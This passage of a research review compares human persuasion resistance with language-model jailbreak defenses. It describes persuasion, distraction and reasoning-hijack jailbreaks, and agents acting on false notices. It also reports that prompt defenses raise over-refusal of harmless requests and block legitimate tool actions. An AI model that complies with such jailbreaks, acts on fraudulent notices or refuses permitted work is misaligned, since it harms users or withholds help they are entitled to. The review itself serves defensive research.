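Reasoning clearly helped QwQ-32B ignore stray instructions, and GPT-5 resisted every attack with medium reasoning. But GPT-5 did worse with a little reasoning than with almost none, and the Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers with reasoning than without. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found an even larger gap for Qwen3-8B, whose safety score was 52.0% with reasoning and 75.6% without. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but increased the risk from the smallest and largest.

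The result for stray instructions comes closest to the human prediction. An unrelated instruction in the middle of a text is a distractor, and the model got better at ignoring it when it could reason for longer. However, the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore such instructions, so the extra reasoning gave it a chance to apply a clear rule. The test with plain harmful requests is weaker evidence about distraction, because those requests had no wrapper to distract the model. Albarracin and Wyer gave both distracted and undistracted students more time. An equivalent test for models would vary both the wrapper and the amount of reasoning, to see whether reasoning helps more when the wrapper is present.

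Extra reasoning may do little, partly because the model's answer is already set. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that the choice between refusing and complying was already strongly encoded when reasoning began, and that later reasoning often had little influence on it. A person who has made up their mind may likewise spend extra time justifying the decision.

The content of a model's reasoning also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao and colleagues found that refusal weakens as unrelated reasoning grows longer. Similarly, Zaremba and colleagues found that at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. They attribute this to unproductive loops, although harder cases could cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

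Extra computation can also help by giving the model more chances to answer, rather than more time to think about one answer. This has no obvious parallel in persuasion research. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones, then drew eight answers to each harmful prompt. Many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers tended to resemble what the model would have written before this training. Choosing the answer least like the original model's reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores on math and general knowledge by 8% and 11%.

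### How much of jailbreaking is distraction?

Persuasive appeals are a useful comparison because they work by giving the model reasons or social cues to comply. Giarrusso and colleagues build on a catalogue of forty techniques from Zeng and colleagues (2024), who grouped them into thirteen strategies and drew many of them from research on how people influence each other.

In *Call Me a Jerk*, Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested seven classic principles of persuasion, such as authority and reciprocity. Across 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to help make a restricted drug. The model complied with 72% of requests that used one of the principles, compared with 33% of closely matched requests that didn't. Because the requests were matched, diluted attention is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the model was small and already complied with a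 third of the control requests.

Persuasion still works on recent models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most effective attack on the newest model tested, Fable 5.1, was PAP, the persuasion method Zeng and colleagues developed. Among attacks that refine their prompts over several rounds, more than half of the successes against Fable 5.1 came in the first round. The study concludes that a small, well-chosen change of framing accounts for most of the attacks' success, which fits persuasion better than overload.

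Giarrusso and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how common distraction is. They labeled each conversation with every family of technique it used, so the same conversation can count in more than one row of the table.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload and attention | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
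| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Misleading examples or context | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and disguise | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The overload family appears in 21% of all conversations and 21% of the successful ones, so its success rate is close to the overall rate of 13.6%. It succeeded about twice as often as asking directly, but only seven direct requests succeeded, so that difference could be due to chance.

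The share of jailbreaks that work by distraction alone is probably lower than these figures suggest, because many of the conversations also used other techniques. The overload family also includes splitting a request into parts and asking for code that serves a harmful purpose, which both hide the request more than they distract from it. But some attacks in other families may also distract the model. The figures come from 48 students attacking one small model, often with goals such as extracting a secret word, so they don't show what attackers do elsewhere.

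### Where the analogy holds

The human and model findings share one structural similarity. Both people and models become worse at telling things apart as relevant material faces more competition from irrelevant material. Distracted students responded about equally to strong and weak arguments, and Llama-3 had more trouble picking out harmful sentences when they were mixed with many harmless ones.

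The similarity between people and models in "overload" and "time to think" is mostly in the wording. Tracking flashing marks leaves a student with less capacity for the speech, whereas a second task gives a model more tokens and more computation. A model can return to the request after a distraction, as a student with more time can return to the newsletter after an interruption, but the model's reasoning adds text that competes with the request for attention.

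Researchers could test the structural similarity more directly by giving a model a borderline request with either a good or a poor justification, then adding unrelated material. If distraction works as it did in the tuition experiment, the unrelated material should make the model comply more often with the poorly justified request and less often with the well-justified one. None of the model experiments compared so far has tested this.

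## How do forewarning and inoculation protect people, and does distraction weaken them?

Warnings and practice rebuttals both make people moderately harder to persuade. A warning seems to work by getting people to think of objections, so it should fail if they are too busy to think. In three experiments, warned people who had to work on an unrelated task before the message resisted it no better than people who had no warning. There is much less evidence about distraction during the message itself, which is more like a jailbreak.

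### Warning people in advance

A warning of topic and position tells people what a speaker will argue, for example that bus fares should rise. A warning of intent tells them only that the speaker wants to change their minds. People who know the position can start thinking of objections right away, but those who know only the intent have nothing specific to object to until the speech begins.

In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence* (1975), Hass and Grady tested this difference by warning people either ten minutes before a message or just before it. Warning people that the message was intended to persuade them made them harder to persuade in both cases. Warning them of its topic and position worked only with the ten-minute delay, which makes sense if people used the time to prepare.

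Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of many such experiments. They measured the effect of a warning in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average attitude with a warning} - \text{average attitude without one}}{\text{standard deviation of attitudes}}$$

A negative *d* means that warned people agreed with the message less. The table shows the average effects after people had received the message.

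| Experiments | Effect of the warning (*d*) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.38 | 17 |
| Warning of intent only | −0.45 | 5 |
| Warning of topic and position only | −0.42 | 7 |
| Topic with personal consequences | −0.92 | 6 |
| Topic with few personal consequences | −0.01 | 6 |
| People listed their thoughts after the warning | −0.64 | 3 |
| People did an unrelated task after the warning | 0.20 | 3 |

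The overall effect of −0.38 means that about 65% of unwarned people agreed with the message more than the average warned person did. The type of warning made little difference on average, but people's stake in the topic mattered a lot. Most of the experiments that varied people's stake told students about a new university policy that would take effect either soon or years later. Warnings had almost no effect on students who would never have to live with the policy.

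Wood and Quinn think that people with something at stake are already inclined to think about the topic, and that a warning turns this thinking against the message. In two 1977 experiments that fit this account, Petty and Cacioppo warned people of a message's topic and position, then had them write down their thoughts before it arrived. People came up with objections, and after the message they agreed with its position less than people who had received neither the warning nor the message (*d* of −0.74 and −0.75).

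But the experimenters asked these participants to list their thoughts. Listing them may have strengthened the participants' resistance, and people who get only a warning may think of fewer objections.

Warning people that a message is meant to persuade them worked about as well as warning them of its topic and position. This counts somewhat against a rival explanation, reactance, in which people resent pressure on their freedom to think as they like and reject the message without considering its arguments. If reactance were the cause, warnings of intent should work best, because they make the pressure most obvious. However, Wood and Quinn point out that few of the experiments measured people's motives directly.

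Warnings also leave much of a message's effect in place. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, warned participants were 0.54 standard deviations less favorable to the message than unwarned ones, but still 0.85 standard deviations more favorable than people who had not received it. The warning therefore removed roughly two fifths of the message's total effect of about 1.39 standard deviations.

A warning can even make people more favorable to a message before it arrives. In 20 studies that measured attitudes at this point, warned people had moved toward the speaker's position by 0.37 standard deviations. The shift was larger when they expected to hear from an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04). Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. The shift mostly disappeared if the experimenters canceled the message.

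### Practicing on weak arguments

Inoculation combines a warning with practice. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis introduced it in 1961, by analogy with vaccines that contain a weakened virus. They studied beliefs that people rarely hear disputed, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People hold such beliefs firmly but have little experience defending them.

An inoculation message first makes people aware that their belief is open to attack. Psychologists call this awareness "threat." The message then presents a weakened argument against the belief and refutes it. *Inoculation theory revisited* (2025) describes a 2013 example about regulating television. The message warned readers that they would meet very persuasive arguments that might make them reconsider. It then raised the objection that free speech protects television programs, and answered that children don't have the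 same free-speech rights as adults.

Another version of that message added that opponents were threatening readers' freedom to think for themselves. These readers objected more to the later attack and changed their minds less. Reactance can therefore strengthen resistance when a message is written to provoke it, even if ordinary warnings of intent have little advantage.

In the early experiments, refuting one set of arguments also helped people resist different arguments on the same topic, so the treatment did more than give them answers to memorize. McGuire compared passive inoculation, in which people read a refutation, with active inoculation, in which they write their own. Reading worked better at first against the arguments covered in the treatment, while writing did relatively better against new arguments and had longer-lasting effects.

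In 2010, Banas and Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had no treatment (*d* = 0.43) and people who had read only arguments supporting their own view (*d* = 0.22). As in the early experiments, it made little difference whether the attack used the same arguments as the treatment.

Two other predictions of the theory failed. Treatments that created more threat did not give more protection, and resistance did not rise to a peak some time after the treatment and then fall. The threat result is a problem for the theory, which holds that threat is what motivates people to build a defense.

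Compton and Ivanov (2012), in *Untangling threat during inoculation theory–conferred resistance*, found that an explicit warning and the refuted arguments both made people feel threatened, and that the warning probably contributed more. Asking people to think about the threat seemed to increase resistance, so threat may matter mainly when people attend to it. It's also possible that the refutations produce most of the resistance and the warning adds little.

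Protection fades as people forget the treatment. In 2025, Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 participants, in which those who remembered an inoculation better stayed protected longer. Boosters, which refresh the original treatment later, helped when they strengthened that memory.

### Learning to recognize manipulation

Classic inoculation prepares people for arguments about one topic. Many newer treatments, known as prebunks, teach people to recognize manipulation techniques that recur across topics, so they can deal with claims nobody has refuted yet. In 2022, researchers tested five short videos on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. Across six randomized experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognizing these techniques and more confident about it. The researchers also tested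 the videos in a field study on YouTube with 22,632 people.

True headlines can also use emotional language, so recognizing a manipulation technique is different from recognizing a falsehood. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the two skills separately in five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines and varying whether each was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

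Judgment did improve when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether something is true. The improvement came from people believing more of the true headlines, whereas prebunks usually aim to reduce belief in false ones. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers suggest that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. They may know how to spot manipulation but not use that knowledge when judging whether a claim is true.

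Accuracy prompts have a better record at changing what people share. One research group combined its own 20 experiments, with 26,863 people, and found that the prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. But someone can decide not to share a headline without getting better at judging whether it's true.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Someone who learns to distrust everything will reject more false headlines, but also more true ones. A defense that makes a language model refuse more harmful requests can similarly cause over-refusal. Signal detection theory separates an improvement in judgment from a general increase in suspicion. If *F* is the share of false headlines that someone rejects and *T* is the share of true ones they reject, then

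$$\text{discrimination} = z(F) - z(T), \qquad \text{suspicion} = \frac{z(F) + z(T)}{2}$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The table shows two imaginary people who both reject more false headlines after training.

| Person | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Discrimination | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
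| After, more suspicious | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| After, better judgment | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

If a study measures only how many false headlines people reject, two people could appear to improve equally even though one of them is no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

This is roughly what critics found when they reanalyzed experiments on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players about misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, the games led players to call more of the items false but did not make them better at telling true from false.

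The newest signal-detection meta-analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies.

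The larger analysis deserves more weight, but it doesn't settle what people have learned. Pennycook and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research used invented material that contained no true or false claims. If only the unreliable items use manipulative techniques, people can do well just by spotting the techniques. That isn't enough when true headlines use them too, which may be why the video by itself failed in their studies.

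A more recent experiment used true and false claims about real events. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. In the main condition, participants read a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies, which included a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false, and practiced identifying the strategies in three claims. Participants in all conditions then rated the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims from 1 to 7.

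The briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this increase was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics and only 0.04 on familiar ones. An accuracy prompt alone produced no significant gain, either overall or on unfamiliar topics. Average belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five conditions (5.08 to 5.09), so the training did not make people cynical.

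After the full briefing, however, only 4.1% of people's explanations for their ratings of false claims named one of the strategies they had learned, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. People could have used the strategies without naming them, but a short briefing doesn't seem to guarantee that they will apply what they learned.

### Can a distracted person use a warning?

If a warning works by making people think of objections, distraction should weaken it. The best evidence comes from three experiments in Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis, in which some people worked on a filler task between the warning and the message. The table shows the effect of the warning compared with getting the message without a warning.

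| Experiment | Effect without the task (*d*) | Effect with the task (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 1992, first experiment | −1.50 | 0.56 |
| Chen and colleagues, 1992, second experiment | −1.57 | 0.12 |
| Romero, Agnew and Insko, 1996 | −0.69 | 0.06 |

The warning had a large effect in all three experiments, but the distracting task eliminated that effect. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, distracted people who had been warned were somewhat easier to persuade than people who had not, although this difference could be due to chance.

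These results come from only three experiments, and the two by Chen and colleagues had the largest warning effects in the analysis. All three used warnings of topic and position, which depend most on preparation. According to Hass and Grady, a warning of intent works even when people have no time to prepare, so a task before the message might not weaken it.

Jonathan Freedman and David Sears combined a warning with distraction much earlier, in a 1965 experiment with high school students. The message argued for limits on teenage driving, which the students had good reason to oppose. The results supported the idea that warnings increase resistance to persuasion, but only minimally supported the idea that distraction reduces it. If distraction has little effect, an experiment can't show much about whether a warning protects people from that effect.

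Wood and Quinn also group this experiment with two others in which people filled out a short questionnaire after the warning and then waited, for a total delay of five to ten minutes. The average effect of the warning was 0.05, which seems to show that even a brief distraction cancels a warning. But the individual results don't support this:

| Experiment | Comparison group | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
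| Apsler and Sears, 1968 | Message without a warning | 0.41 |
| Freedman and Sears, 1965 | No message | 0.09 |
| Hass and Grady, 1975 | Message without a warning | −0.76 |

Freedman and Sears's figure compares warned students with students who hadn't heard the message, so a result near zero means the message barely changed the warned students' attitudes. The warning may have worked well or the message may have been weak, but neither would mean that distraction canceled the warning. Because the experiment was large, it accounts for nearly three quarters of the weight in the average.

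The other two experiments had opposite results. In Apsler and Sears's experiment, the warning made people much easier to persuade when the topic had few consequences for them (1.13), but not when it would affect them soon (−0.17). In Hass and Grady's experiment, people resisted strongly despite the questionnaire. A short interruption may do little harm if people care about the topic and have time to think afterwards. In three experiments on topics that mattered to the participants, a delay of two to ten minutes after the warning increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations compared with no delay.

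In his 1976 thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, Philip Tetlock had some people read refutations before an attack on a widely shared belief, and crossed this with three levels of distraction. People who read the refutations raised more objections and were less persuaded. Distraction had no effect on anything he measured, including how well people understood the message.

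This doesn't show that inoculation withstands distraction, because the distraction may have been too weak. The topic could also explain the result, since people have few objections ready when someone attacks a belief they have never had to defend, and distraction then has little to disrupt. Tetlock recommended repeating the experiment with a more controversial topic. The groups were also small, with 100 participants in total across his two experiments.

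These results suggest that a warning of topic and position should help only if people have time to prepare before the message or enough spare capacity to think of objections during it. A warning of intent needs no preparation time, but it should still fail under heavy distraction if it works by making people examine the arguments. If it works through reactance, distraction should matter less, because people can reject a message without examining it.

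Refuted examples should protect distracted people better than a plain warning, because people already have an objection and only have to remember it. They would still need to notice that it applies, which could be difficult if the attack looks very different from the example. To test these predictions, researchers would have to give people either a warning or a refuted example and then distract them during the message. The distraction would need to be strong enough to affect people who had received neither.

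### Protections to look for in models

Studies of people often combine several protections, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. *Countering Misinformation*, a review of such protections, distinguishes boosting, which improves people's skills, from nudging, which guides their behavior. Inoculation is a form of boosting, and accuracy prompts are a form of nudging. The table separates the protections further so that we can look for a counterpart to each in language models.

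| Protection | What people receive | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice that someone will try to persuade them | Moderate resistance on average, but none when an unrelated task took up the time before the message |
| Refuted example | A weakened argument and an answer to it | Moderate resistance, usually tested together with a warning |
| Technique training | An explanation of common forms of manipulation | Better recognition of techniques, with mixed results for judging truth |
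| Accuracy prompt | A request to consider whether something is true | Less willingness to share false headlines, and better judgment when combined with a video |
| Active practice | An exercise in writing refutations or spotting techniques | Longer-lasting protection in early experiments, but sometimes weaker at first |
| Booster | A later reminder or repetition of the treatment | Slower loss of protection when it strengthens memory |

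## Do warnings and rebuttals in the prompt protect language models?

A warning in the prompt makes most language models safer, but it also makes some of them refuse legitimate tasks. Adding example attacks and rebuttals, as researchers do to inoculate people against persuasion, hasn't reliably worked better than a warning alone. Short reminders to behave responsibly still stop many jailbreaks in recent tests, though they seem to help much less when the prompt is very long.

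### Warning models about false notices

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the protections known from research on people. They used AI models to write 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details, as familiar scams do. The other 117 gave wrong information about schedules, locations or procedures.

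Five models each read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools that could submit forms, make payments, send messages and add calendar events. An action counted as harmful if the model issued a complete tool call with the harmful content.

In some conditions, the models first received a message. A 44-word forewarning said that fraudsters often use urgent deadlines, account checks and fees, and told the model to verify such claims through an official channel before acting. Two longer prebunks each combined a warning with an AI-generated example and a refutation. One example was written like a news report, and the other was a notice telling the reader to do something, as the test notices did. A control message of similar length covered an unrelated topic. In another condition, the researchers reminded the model of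 the rating it had just given. The table shows how often the models carried out the harmful action.

| Model | No message | Unrelated message | Forewarning | Prebunk (report) | Prebunk (notice) | Reminder of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
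| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 51% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 11% |

Compared with the unrelated message, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. The fifth, Qwen3-14B, acted on nearly every false notice in every condition. This comparison overstates the benefit for Gemma-2-9B, because the unrelated message slightly increased that model's harmful actions. Compared with no message, the warning reduced them by only 4 points.

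Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning on any model, and on Llama both did clearly worse. Studies of people rarely separate the effect of the warning from that of the refuted examples, but in these models most of the protection seems to come from the warning.

In a smaller, earlier experiment by the same team, the examples worked better on one model. This experiment used 20 notices that the researchers wrote themselves and a shorter prebunk, which described one misleading notice and named its manipulation techniques. Gemma-2-27B carried out 77% of the harmful actions with no message, 44% after a forewarning and 23% after this prebunk. But the prebunk only did about as well as the forewarning on Gemma-2-9B (36% against 38%) and did worse on Llama (32% against 20%). It also differed from the team's other prebunk in length and format, so the example may not explain why it worked better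 on Gemma-2-27B.

### Better judgment or more caution?

The forewarning also made models carry out fewer genuine requests. Gemini-3.6-Flash completed 89% of them without the warning and 48% with it. The next table uses the discrimination and suspicion scores applied earlier to headlines to check whether three models became more selective or just more cautious. It counts every notice a model didn't act on correctly as rejected.

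| Model | Message | False notices rejected | Genuine notices rejected | Discrimination | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | None | 71% | 11% | 1.78 | −0.34 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Forewarning | 93% | 52% | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25% | 4% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Forewarning | 47% | 22% | 0.70 | −0.42 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 28% | 1% | 1.74 | −1.45 |
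| Gemma-2-27B | Forewarning | 48% | 8% | 1.35 | −0.73 |

By this measure, the warning made all three models more suspicious without making any of them more selective. The scores are rough, especially for Gemma, because they change a lot when a share is close to zero. Some of the actions may also have been lost simply because the models followed the warning. It told them to verify claims before acting, but none of their tools could do this, so a model that followed it strictly would have had to decline many genuine requests.

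Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are. Suppose Gemini handles 1,000 notices and 100 of them are false. At these rates, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and block 369 legitimate ones.

The models' credibility ratings improved more than their actions did. Kanaan and colleagues measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen genuine notice above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would give 0.5. The forewarning and both prebunks raised this chance in all five models, by 0.02 to 0.20. Even Qwen3-14B got better at rating the notices but still acted on almost all of them.

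In a separate test on news-like text, some messages made models more skeptical without improving their judgment. An unrelated message made Llama noticeably more skeptical but left its ability to tell AI-generated items from genuine ones almost unchanged (0.672 before and 0.671 after). On Gemma-2-27B, a forewarning raised this ability from 0.755 to 0.816, while adding AI-generated examples lowered it to 0.683. These figures don't measure how well the models detect falsehoods, because most of the 150 generated items the researchers checked were true and none was verifiably false.

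### Asking for a judgment first

The credibility question also protected the models. Removing it raised the rate of harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points, from about 72% to 87%. The increase was 27 points for requests involving payments or login details and 7 points for the other notices.

This makes the question closely comparable to the accuracy prompt. It may interfere less with genuine requests than a warning does, since both models tested completed 97.5% of them with or without the question. On 204 real scams and false claims, asking the model for a rating first reduced harmful actions from 92% to 78% on Llama and from 94% to 87% on Gemma-2-9B. These results come from single runs on two small models.

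Asking a model to rate a notice doesn't ensure that it acts on its rating. With no other protection, the five models carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful actions in notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini rejected every attempt to get payments or login details, but acted on 48% of the other false notices despite giving them an average rating of 1.70.

The user's request seems to affect the assistant's behavior more than how credible the notice looks. When the user only forwarded the notice and let the assistant decide how to handle it, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, though legitimate actions fell about as much. Adding signs of a scam, such as spelling errors and urgent wording, lowered the notice's average credibility rating by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 points.

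Some jailbroken models similarly represent a request as harmful and comply anyway. But these notices differ from jailbreaks because the user is honest and a third party is trying to deceive the assistant, so a warning can lead the model to side with the user against the notice. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so a warning has to make the model distrust the person it is trying to help.

### Reminders and priorities

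Developers have used reminders against jailbreaks since 2023. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea from psychological research on how people use cues to remember tasks and control their behavior. They remind the model, before and after the user's message, to be responsible and avoid harmful content.

Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreak wrappers with 10 harmful requests. The reminder reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT, from 20% to 5% on GPT-4 and from 14% to 5% on Llama-2. On Vicuna, whose developers had not emphasized safety in training, the rate fell only from 87% to 70%. They concluded that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the values it is reminded of. Similarly, warnings do little for people who have no stake in the topic.

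ChatGPT did about as well with the reminder as without it on a set of language comprehension tasks. But those tasks are poor at detecting over-refusal, because few comprehension questions look dangerous.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, thought reminders were not enough because a model trained to be both helpful and safe may learn that safety matters without learning what to do when the two goals conflict. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first, gives one example of a harmless request answered helpfully and one of a harmful request refused, and has the model briefly consider whether answering would break the rule. The table shows the average attack success rate for four of the seven models they tested, across 50 jailbreak wrappers and 20 harmful questions.

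| Model | No defense | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

Goal prioritization did better than the reminder on average, but it combines a rule, two examples and a reasoning step, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the improvement. On ChatGPT, attacks adapted to the defense succeeded 7.8% of the time, about twice as often as the original ones. The prompt also made ordinary answers worse in one comparison, where ChatGPT's win rate fell from 96% to 88% and that of Vicuna-7B, a smaller model, fell from 73% to 50%.

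Eight of the wrappers in this test are labeled "attention shifting". They restrict the words the model can use or put the harmful request in a harmless format. If distraction stops a model from using a warning, warnings should work worst against these wrappers, but the results are mixed. On ChatGPT, the reminder reduced the success of these attacks by 45%, compared with 58% for all attacks together. On GPT-4, the two reductions were nearly equal (83% and 85%). On all three Vicuna models, the reminder worked better against attention-shifting wrappers than against the average attack. This is only a weak test of distraction, because the label describes how the prompts look and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure attention.

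### Refusal examples and newer tests

Another defense puts examples of refusals into the prompt. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) introduced this method as in-context defense. The developer pairs several harmful requests with refusals and places them before the user's message, as if they were earlier turns in the conversation.

These examples leave out an important part of inoculation, the refutation. A refusal example may show the model only that it should decline.

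Newer models refuse more harmful requests without these prompts, so the prompts may add less today than they did in the early results. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested them again on Llama-3.1-8B, using nine kinds of jailbreak and 50 harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which includes innocent questions with alarming words. They also tested intention analysis, which asks the model to work out the purpose of a request before answering. The table includes over-refusal on a second model, Qwen3.5-4B.

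| Defense | Jailbreak success, Llama | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Goal prioritization | 6.2% | 17.6% | 7.2% |
| Refusal examples | 20.2% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Intention analysis | 4.2% | 32.4% | 23.2% |

The reminder and goal prioritization still stopped most of the jailbreaks that had worked on Llama. But both more than doubled Llama's over-refusal, and intention analysis quadrupled it. The reminder increased over-refusal much less in Qwen, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will have the same side effects on another.

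Refusal examples caused little over-refusal but gave the least protection. They reduced the success rate of an attack that encodes the request from 40% to 0%. Against readable jailbreaks written by a search program, they reduced the success rate only from 76% to 66%, while the reminder reduced it to 20%.

If we treat jailbreaks as the false items and XSTest's harmless prompts as the true ones, all four defenses seem to improve Llama's discrimination, from 1.8 to between 2.2 and 2.5. This looks better than the result for false notices, but the comparison is too easy because only the harmful requests came in jailbreak wrappers. A model could improve its score by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. A harder test would put harmless requests in the same wrappers.

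Technique training also has a counterpart in language models. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that analyzes successful attacks and writes rules about their format or method. After the system had learned from four families of attack, its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 9.6%. The remaining mistakes came from a classifier that mistook harmless phrases for attacks, such as "kill a process" on a computer.

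Persuasive appeals may need a warning of their own. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that such appeals raised the attack success rate on every model tested. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), researchers told models to check a message's logic and evidence and look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. This made several models clearly harder to persuade, including some that had been easy to persuade before. The instruction is a fairly direct request for counterarguing, but the experiment tested models persuading each other, so it doesn't show whether the instruction would stop a persuasive jailbreak.

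Reminders can also change a model's final answer without changing the steps that lead to it. Mia and colleagues tested an AI agent that plans, uses tools and stores information in memory. In an attack on its memory, the reminder reduced harmful final answers from 17% to 6%, but about 93% of the memory content was unsafe with or without it. In an attack on its planning, the reminder hardly changed the share of unsafe plans (91% without it and 89% with it) or the share of harmful answers. If an agent can send messages or make payments, an unsafe step may do damage before the final answer appears.

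### Inoculation by analyzing intent

*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) explicitly bases its method for detecting disinformation on McGuire's theory. The model first receives a text with descriptions of five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, and outputs whether each aim is present and why. It then receives the text again, along with its own analysis and a warning about hidden malicious intent, and classifies the text as disinformation or not. In McGuire's terms, the warning is the threat and the analysis takes the place of the refutation.

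This resembles active inoculation more than the ready-made prebunks in *Beyond Belief* do. The researchers tested it with five models on five English datasets and measured the results with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

A hit is disinformation that the model catches, and a false alarm is a credible text that it wrongly flags. The average score rose from 0.716 to 0.778. The gain was larger for articles (0.731 to 0.805) than for social media posts (0.686 to 0.720), perhaps because articles contain more evidence of intent. In six other languages, scores improved by about 20% on average.

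The scores also improved when the ordinary prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so extra reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. Modzelewski and colleagues also found that detection was generally better when judgments about intent were correct.

However, a model can raise its F1 score by becoming more suspicious. For example, given 100 false texts and 100 true ones, a model that catches 60 of the false texts and wrongly flags 10 true ones has an F1 score of 0.71. If it becomes more suspicious, catching 80 and wrongly flagging 28, its score rises to 0.77, even though its discrimination falls slightly, from 1.53 to 1.42. The improvement in English is about the same size, so the average F1 scores are consistent with the models simply flagging more texts.

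For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent is intention analysis. Of the four prompts in the 2026 comparison, it protected Llama best but also caused the most over-refusal. Looking for bad intent may lead models to find it in innocent requests.

### Does a warning fade in a long prompt?

Inoculation protects people less as they forget it. A model doesn't forget a warning in this way, because the full text usually stays in its input. But everything that comes after the warning also affects the model's response and can outweigh it.

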